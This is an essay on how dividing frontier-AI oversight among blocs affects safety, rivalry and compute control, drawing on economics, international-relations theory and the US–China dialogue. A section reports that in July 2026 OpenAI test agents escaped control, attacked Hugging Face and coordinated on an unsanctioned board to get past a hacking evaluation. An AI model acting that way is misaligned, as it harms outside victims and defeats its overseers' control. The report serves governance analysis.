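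A bloc can sometimes pass the cost of a rule to foreigners. If foreign companies bore three-quarters of the cost, one of four blocs would pay 1 and gain 2.5, so it would adopt the rule. The EU is in roughly this position because it mainly oversees foreign developers. Countries that import AI may therefore regulate it more strictly than those that build it, and sometimes too strictly, because they ignore the costs to other countries.

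The example favors the world body most because it assumes a single decision-maker that counts everyone's interests. Suppose four blocs had to agree unanimously on a rule for developers in one of them. That bloc would lose 1.5 and veto the rule. The other three would gain a total of 7.5, so they could compensate it, but they would have to agree on who would pay. A reciprocal deal in which all four adopted the rule would benefit everyone, provided that each trusted the others to comply.

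### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in late August. One of the firms, METR, found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation.

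In the invented example, OpenAI chose the test and its safeguards, but part of the damage fell on a company that had no say in either. The division among blocs did not cause this imbalance, because both companies are headquartered in the United States and one national regulator could have covered them. But agents with internet access can attack a server in any country, and the next victim might have no legal claim on the regulator responsible for the test.

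*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. The study covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. None of the twenty has a binding requirement to report near misses, or a body responsible for combining reports from different developers. If agents escaped in the same way from companies in two blocs, nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

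### The case for division

Advocates of divided oversight stress that nobody yet knows which rules work. Separate governments can try different ones, watch the results and copy what succeeds, a process that political scientists call experimentalist governance. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that this approach suits AI because regulators face so much uncertainty. The invented example assumed everyone knew that the rule would prevent 10 units of harm. If it prevented none, a world body would have imposed a useless burden on everybody.

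*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries in support of a networked approach. In those studies, governments, users and private groups shared the management of a resource without a single controller. Many of Ostrom's successful cases had clear boundaries and users who could watch one another, and frontier AI has neither. Governments can fairly quickly compare two rules for labelling chatbots, but a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster may seem to work for years before it fails, and the victims may live in a country that never agreed to try it.

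Regional bodies may also act sooner than global ones. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules while blocs such as ASEAN move fast enough for their own rules to take hold. However, ASEAN's own guide is voluntary. Its member Vietnam moved quickly through a national law, enacted in December 2025 and in force from 1 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law*. Vietnam's law is better evidence that national governments can act quickly than that regional organisations can.

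Local rules can fit local needs. The African Union emphasises control over data to prevent digital colonialism, while APEC promotes cross-border data flows to increase trade. The Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) treats both as rational responses to different economies. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects governance to emerge where organisations use AI, for instance in credit decisions and medical diagnostics. It contrasts this with governing chips and data centres. The argument is persuasive for a bank's lending software, whose errors mostly affect the bank's own customers, but much less so for a model that could help an attacker anywhere.

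Rules tailored to a region can also be lighter. Diplomatic Courier's *The Case for Regional AI Governance* cites regional bodies' ability to focus more on creating markets and less on constraints as an advantage. That may be good economic policy, but it gives little reason to expect stricter oversight of frontier developers.

Division should also avoid a single point of failure. An October 2026 commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, compares regional cooperation to a network of routes, less vulnerable to congestion at any one point. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether a model must pass every regime or only its developer's own. In another invented example, each regime has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, independently of the others. If a developer must satisfy three regimes before release, the chance that all three miss the model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2,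 or 0.8%. If each regime checks only its own developers, and each region has one dangerous model, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. A single world body that made one decision for all three models would miss them 20% of the time.

Regulators whose checks overlap therefore provide protection that regulators with separate territories do not. The EU adds such a check on American models sold in Europe, but it provides much less protection against dangers that arise before release, as they did in July 2026.

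### Whom fragmentation serves

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states maintain and even promote fragmentation because it preserves their dominance at a time when people increasingly regard open hierarchy as illegitimate. In their account, narrow agreements prevent weaker states from building coalitions across issues, and unclear boundaries between institutions make it hard for international legal bodies to reconcile the rules. Because the system looks unplanned, powerful states can also avoid responsibility for its faults. Benvenisti and Downs reject the comparison many legal scholars have made between competition among institutions and a healthy market.

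Benvenisti and Downs identify four methods that powerful states use: creating many narrow agreements, negotiating in one-off or infrequent meetings, limiting the authority of treaty bodies, and threatening to leave a regime or switch to another. Parts of AI governance look similar. For example, a member of the Pax Silica supply-chain group with useful minerals or factories cannot easily use them there to bargain for a say in model safety, and the US–China dialogue excludes all other countries. In 1945, by contrast, Latin American states won a right of collective self-defence partly because the great powers needed their support for a single charter.

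Large companies may benefit too. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* observes that multinational technology firms can pay lawyers to handle dozens of regulatory systems, which start-ups often cannot do.

A general body can also entrench powerful states, as the UN Security Council does through the veto. Fragmentation lets dissatisfied states found their own institutions, which the political scientists Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues use this idea to interpret WAICO, but WAICO began as a proposal by China, one of the two leading AI powers. Smaller states gain some bargaining power because they can choose between China's forum and those of its rivals, but few could have created an alternative on that scale themselves. Benvenisti and Downs seem largely right on this point, since division gives weaker states more forums to choose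 from but not necessarily more influence over frontier developers.

### Did other states copy the EU?

Division need not weaken oversight if one bloc's strict rules spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. Other governments may copy EU law, or companies may apply EU standards everywhere because separate versions cost too much. According to Crum, the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, inspired laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

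Governments have copied the EU's frontier rules far less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in its sample, of which 85 (22%) were binding law in force. The EU had 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Only the EU and South Korea used a training-compute threshold, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

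South Korea came closest to the EU's approach, but its rules are much weaker. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it crosses a compute threshold, though the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least 700 times as large.

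The EU has had more influence on AI law in general. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems into risk classes similar to the EU's, which Baker McKenzie calls a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect. Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to CEPA. But Britain, Japan and Singapore chose lighter approaches, and The Star's *Brave new world* (2026) divides countries roughly into those with risk-based rules like the EU's and those with guidelines meant to encourage innovation. In June 2026 the think tank Chatham House concluded that the Brussels effect had "yet to materialize in AI", saying that investment attracts governments more than comprehensive policy does.

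Counting binding laws may understate the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but *Mapping* cites an expert who said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". *Mapping* also bases its categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. Neither point changes the finding that most governments in the sample have no legal power to make a foreign developer test its model.

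Evidence on companies is more favourable to the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of almost 3,000 companies, and nearly half of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. A company can cite a law without changing its products, so these figures are better evidence of attention than of compliance.

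Companies are more likely to apply EU standards worldwide when compliance requires changes to their systems or models than when it requires only extra documents. To meet the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. A developer can meet a documentation rule by giving the documents only to European customers while selling the same model everywhere. But if a rule requires changing the model, a separate European version may cost more than selling the safer one worldwide. Most major AI companies have joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and many of its safety measures apply to the model. The EU therefore has a better chance of improving frontier models abroad through companies than through other countries' laws. It loses that influence if a developer keeps a model out of Europe.

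### Two UN groups and one set of cyber norms

The UN's talks on cybersecurity allow a more direct comparison, because two rival groups discussed much the same questions at the same time. A small group of government experts agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for states, but the next group failed to produce a report in 2017. In 2018 the General Assembly approved both a US proposal for another expert group, with 25 members and closed meetings, and a Russian proposal for an open-ended group that any UN member could join.

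Each side distrusted the other's forum. As Marconi and Greco explain, Russia said it wanted to avoid "club agreements" among a few powerful countries. The United States, the EU and their partners feared that if an open group were the only venue, state sovereignty would become the dominant concern. They also wanted to protect what earlier expert groups had achieved.

After the split, both groups worked from the same norms instead of writing rival codes. The Strategist's *Six years in the making* reported that in March 2021 the open group reaffirmed the 2015 framework and its 11 norms. The expert group finished two months later with practical guidance on carrying out those norms, according to the American Society of International Law's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*.

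The expert group's report recognised that international humanitarian law applies to cyber operations during armed conflict, while the open group's report did not mention that law. ASIL lists China among the states that opposed applying it, for fear of legitimising the militarisation of cyberspace. Yet China belonged to the expert group, which adopted its report by consensus. The smaller group produced a stronger text, but many more governments took part in endorsing the shared norms through the larger one. This fits the trade-off between strictness and wide membership that Cihon and colleagues described.

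The two groups duplicated work. The open group largely repeated points from earlier expert reports, and its chair recorded unresolved matters in a separate summary that states did not have to approve. In July 2025 governments agreed by consensus to create one permanent Global Mechanism, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that the mechanism held its organisational session in March 2026. The 11 norms had survived the division, and WiredGov's *UN Norms* says the 2025 agreement solidified their place.

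The norms were easy to reaffirm because breaking them carried no penalty. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights organisation, pointed out that states were attacking critical infrastructure while publicly endorsing the framework's norm against doing so. Both groups also started from a text that a single forum had written before the split, and both reported to the General Assembly. The United States, China and the EU have not agreed on a comparable list of norms for frontier AI developers.

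## Does dividing oversight among blocs revive balance-of-power competition?

Dividing oversight among blocs can worsen balance-of-power competition, but it probably does not start it. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips years before China proposed WAICO, and American companies race one another under a single government. Separate oversight adds to the rivalry mainly because each side withholds evidence about its own models, so the other has to plan for the worst.

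### Why defensive moves look threatening

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and those states respond with similar steps. Jervis compared the situation to a stag hunt. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but they can catch it only if everyone stays in place, and each may run after a passing hare if he doubts the others.

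Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when outsiders could not tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Frontier AI may come close to meeting both conditions in cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a foreign observer who sees only a data centre cannot tell which the owner intends. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, since defenders can scan their own software first.

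The American and Chinese governments both describe their policies as defensive. In November 2026, Bessent said that keeping US labs' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. On 1 December, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that American limits on remote access to overseas computing power were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. The spokesperson called China's own disputed laws defensive, the Hong Kong journalist 蕭 reported in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Both governments may be sincere, but the security dilemma would still operate.

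### Two powers or many

Woodrow Wilson wanted a community of power to replace the balance of power. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz thought states would keep balancing against one another whatever institutions they built, and that two great powers would do so more safely than several. Each of the two relies mainly on its own resources, so an ally's defection cannot ruin it and a reckless ally is less likely to drag it into war. Each also knows that the other is its main threat. The number of pairs that could quarrel rises quickly as powers are added, from one pair among two powers to three among three and ten among five.

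Karl Deutsch and David Singer had reached the opposite conclusion in 1964. They argued that when there are more powers, each has less attention to give any one rival, and states that oppose each other on one question may be partners on another. The Cold War cannot settle the disagreement, because it was a single case and nuclear weapons may explain why the superpowers never fought each other directly.

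Waltz counted powers by their capabilities, and by that standard frontier AI has two, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. The EU writes the strictest rules, but regulating other countries' companies does not give it comparable capability. If Waltz was right, having two powers rather than several lowers the risk of war. But he also expected two dominant powers to watch each other closely and match each other's efforts, which is much less reassuring for AI safety.

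### When safety evidence becomes a secret

Testers judge how dangerous a model is largely by measuring what it can do. To learn whether it could help someone attack a power grid, for example, they have to test how well it breaks into computers. A rival could learn from a full report of the results how strong the model is and perhaps how to copy its methods. The more a test reveals, the stronger a government's reasons for classifying it, as the United States has done with its test of models' cyber capabilities.

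In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and the statement did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. Secrecy was sensible because publication could have helped attackers, but governments without a briefing had to guess from public statements whether their own secrets were at risk and how far ahead the American models were.

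A common oversight body would have the same difficulty, because its inspectors would learn things members wanted to hide. However, it could report that a model had passed an agreed test without releasing the details. Blocs without an agreed test have far fewer options between full disclosure and silence.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

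Teams also care who wins. Each values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0 a team does not mind losing, and with *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.1, and B could win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to B, while letting A win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B would lower its safety level to win. A can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B gains nothing by undercutting A. A wins the race with a 60% chance of disaster.

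The general rule for two teams that know each other's capabilities is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A's lead of 0.2, divided by an enmity of 0.5, gives a safety level of 0.4. Full enmity would halve that level to 0.2, while at an enmity of 0.2 or less A could take every precaution.

If teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *e*), as long as this does not exceed 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, averaged over the possible capabilities.

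| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

A third team raises the risk in each case, partly because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. But when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capabilities, adding a team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious and still win.

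Armstrong and colleagues concluded, surprisingly, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The effect is clearest when teams learn their own strength, since a team that discovers it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. Learning about rivals has mixed effects. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a team with a long lead learns that it can be careful and still win. Governments already know something about their own developers, so the model gives no general reason for blocs to hide their test results from each other.

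Dividing oversight does not add teams in this model, because the teams are the companies building AI, and their number stays the same. It could increase enmity if companies and officials came to treat a foreign success as a national defeat. It could also prevent an agreement between the teams, but the model does not include agreements. The model has a single race with one winner, and it includes no sabotage and no government that can inspect or punish a team.

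In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would bring a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. A rival might attack to prevent the other side from gaining that advantage, and haste would make loss of control more likely. They described this as a trust dilemma, much like Jervis's stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

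Armstrong and colleagues also left out imitation, which could matter a great deal between the United States and China. Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely.

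Suppose following American labs gives Chinese labs about six months of progress. If American labs then delayed releasing finished models by an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. These are estimates, and the benefit of imitation is hard to measure. If they are roughly right, a leader can be more cautious than the equation for two teams implies.

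### Keeping one bloc ahead

Anthropic's chief executive has made the best-known recent case for a bloc that stays ahead in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. First, outside evaluators would get access to each company similar to that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

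A lead gives the companies in front time to be careful, as in the model, and democratic governments may find it easier to trust one another's inspectors. But Amodei accepts that Chinese projects would overtake American ones if the democracies slowed by more than their lead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), Anthropic would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, and Amodei supported three bills to tighten export controls on technology such as AI chips.

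Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. She concludes from their policies that they implicitly consider a larger lead always better. American officials and commentators also keep finding new areas in which China might be catching up, even though its models have consistently trailed. A government may therefore never slow down if it waits until it feels secure.

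Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but raises the further difficulty of how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China would have every reason to spend more on catching up. Bessent has said that China is ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence because it is trying to build its own. This fits the expectation, although he also thinks China is many years behind.

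Under the equation for two teams, a growing lead may not help if enmity grows with it. If export controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also increased enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4, since 0.2 ÷ 0.5 and 0.3 ÷ 0.75 are equal.

Critics see the same problem inside the United States. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay at the frontier leads other companies to race too, even if its example also improves their safety practices. Coordination among democracies would address this directly, and it is the strongest part of Amodei's plan because it would slow several leading developers without requiring them or their governments to trust China.

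### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that rivals would let one state take a decisive lead. They described a form of deterrence, analogous to nuclear deterrence, that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival seeking AI dominance could sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. No state would seek dominance because each would expect its rivals to respond this way.

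Hendrycks and colleagues thought states were already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to hide. They wanted governments to stabilise the arrangement by stating how they would escalate, placing large data centres away from cities and making projects easier to inspect. Their scheme requires little goodwill and no common regulator, so it suits a world divided into blocs.

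Deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing and to agree, at least roughly, on what would provoke an attack. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is a distinct event, an AI project can become threatening gradually, and some improvements come from better software running in the same buildings. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven much faster progress since the summer of 2026. Rivals watching from outside might notice such progress late, or suspect it when it was not happening.

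A state could mistakenly suspect a harmless project and sabotage it, and the victim might retaliate. Waltz's argument that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with several has some force here, because two powers have to understand only each other's warnings. If five states could sabotage AI projects, a developer would have to satisfy all of them, and a government whose training run failed would have more suspects.

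Deterrence might stop a state from seeking dominance, but that is a narrow danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not part of a national bid for power. If similar agents damaged a Chinese network, officials would need a quick way to find out whether the damage was an accident or an attack.

### Managing the risk together

The first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the two sides came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly says that China treated the talks as part of a broader effort to steady relations, while the United States treated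 them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

The United States and China tried again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for government talks. Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals is a promising subject because neither government gains when these groups obtain one.

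Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue before the end*. Because both men also lead their countries' trade negotiations, the dialogue gets regular meetings and senior attention, but tariff disputes could also disrupt it. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, ABC News reported. The arrangement also makes it tempting to exchange chips for safety promises, a bargain that the Carnegie Endowment urges Washington to reject.

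The September summit produced the agreement on an incident channel, but the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz pointed out. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their main companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

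Under Chan's threshold, a government might never use the channel to report an intrusion that caused little damage, like the one at Hugging Face, even though that report could be the other government's best early warning. A lower threshold would produce more warnings but also reveal more about what each side's models can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

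Bessent said on 10 November that the next dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any decisions or confirmed that the session had taken place. Shared testing methods would be the more valuable result, since officials could use them before an accident as well as after one.

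The understanding of 19 November on military AI is also thin. VOA later reported that no written statement released after the meeting included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's own account called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to approve each strike.

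The newer understanding, at least as Bessent described it, extends an earlier promise. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding would cover many more operations, including some in which speed is an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations. A human would then still be nominally involved but have little time to disagree.

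Chinese experts have shown more interest in shared safety measures than in slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's November essay, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most and restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, favoured safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their proposals match what Triolo thinks an incident channel would need.

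So far, joint management has given the United States and China a place to talk but very little to enforce. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He saw China's position as an obstacle because China is far enough behind to want to catch up and close enough to believe it can. The policies of seeking a lead and seeking cooperation also coexist. Bessent wants both the American lead and the dialogue, and Amodei's plan ends with an attempt at global coordination. Whether the two policies can continue together depends on how threatening China finds the pursuit of a lead.

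### Competing institutions and Southeast Asia

States dissatisfied with existing institutions can move an issue to another forum or found rival institutions instead of turning to weapons or alliances. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described both strategies in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) and called the second competitive regime creation.

Competition between international agencies can be harmless. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The two agencies later agreed to work together. Such competition becomes balance-of-power competition when membership brings military support, or when a great power makes access to important technology depend on loyalty.

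Southeast Asian governments have so far avoided siding fully with one bloc. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members belong to WAICO, while Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica. Vietnam joined WAICO only months after its own EU-style AI law came into force. Political scientists call this hedging, meaning that a state takes what several powers offer and avoids depending on any one of them.

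Hedging is easier while the institutions serve different purposes, as WAICO and Pax Silica do, because a government can find both useful. Neither has split Southeast Asia into two closed camps, which suggests that competitive regime creation describes the region better than balance-of-power theory. This competition also gives governments there some influence, because each great power has to offer them something.

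Great powers can make hedging harder. The American restrictions of 16 November cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A Southeast Asian government that wants advanced American chips for its data centres may have to help keep Chinese customers from using them, whatever organisations it belongs to. Its choice would then depend more on its suppliers than on whose rules it preferred.

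### Which came first, rivalry or separate institutions?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, would expect rivalry to divide institutions and doubt that the institutions have much effect in return. The order of events supports the claim that rivalry comes first. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost three years before China proposed WAICO. Great-power cooperation had also broken down before NATO and the Warsaw Pact existed.

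Separate oversight does not reliably produce rivalry. The EU and the United States apply very different rules to the same companies, and they argue about those rules without arming against each other. American developers compete intensely even though they share one national government. The Business Times reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Fear of a foreign rival may add to the pressure on these companies, but customers and investors would create much of it anyway.

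The second part of the realist argument is weaker. The security dilemma Jervis described can persist between states that would both prefer to stop competing, and what they know about each other affects whether they can stop. Oversight institutions can prolong an existing rivalry if they collect evidence separately, define incidents differently and meet only with their own side. No one has measured this effect for AI, and the main institutions are too new for a fair comparison.

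Rivals can also build something together while they are still rivals. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, even as both continued to build nuclear weapons, because each could see that a misunderstanding might start a war neither wanted. The United States and China have a similar reason to agree on when one must warn the other about an escaped AI agent, even if they keep competing over chips and models.

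## How does the concentration of computing power limit what a bloc can oversee?

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Most of these chips are in the United States, belong to American companies or use American designs. A government with no control over them can set conditions for selling a model in its market, but it cannot stop a developer elsewhere from training one. Control over compute, the processing power of such chips, therefore gives the United States, and to a lesser extent China, a kind of authority over frontier AI that other governments cannot acquire by passing laws. How long that authority lasts depends on who makes the chips and how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach the same level of capability.

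### Who has the compute

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Governments do not publish registers of who holds AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates national shares from customs records and domestic chip production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China made itself. The American share rose from roughly 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a summary of the same data by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. China received 18% of the chips by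 number, but they were weaker on average.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the upper estimate is less than a tenth of Stanford's world total, so correcting for smuggling could not plausibly bring China close to the United States.

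The gap also appears between individual data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, held 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch's analysts estimated the site's computing power largely from satellite photographs, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. They counted and measured the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred how much electricity the buildings could use. The total was 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which were running. The capacities of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) gave similar figures. The analysts then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that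 the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s and supply nearly all of the site's computing power.

Chips, rather than electricity, limit Horinger's computing power. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as those a Chinese site would use, so a Chinese site with the same electricity supply as an American one would have only about 40% of its compute.

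Even with 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, Horinger could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three and a half days if the whole site were used for one training run. This assumes that each of its 81,000 H100-equivalents performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, so the run would take 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) seconds.

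### Territory, ownership and supply

The share of computing power located in each country is only one of the things that matter for oversight. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, examined how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They studied nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

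ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. Most governments therefore have no such site at home to inspect. The count understates the concentration because it treats small and large regions alike and leaves out private sites such as Colossus 2.

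| Control over | What a government can do with it | The American position |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Inspect a site, demand its records, cut off its power | 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 |
| The owner | Order the company to refuse a customer or hand over data, even at a foreign site | Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
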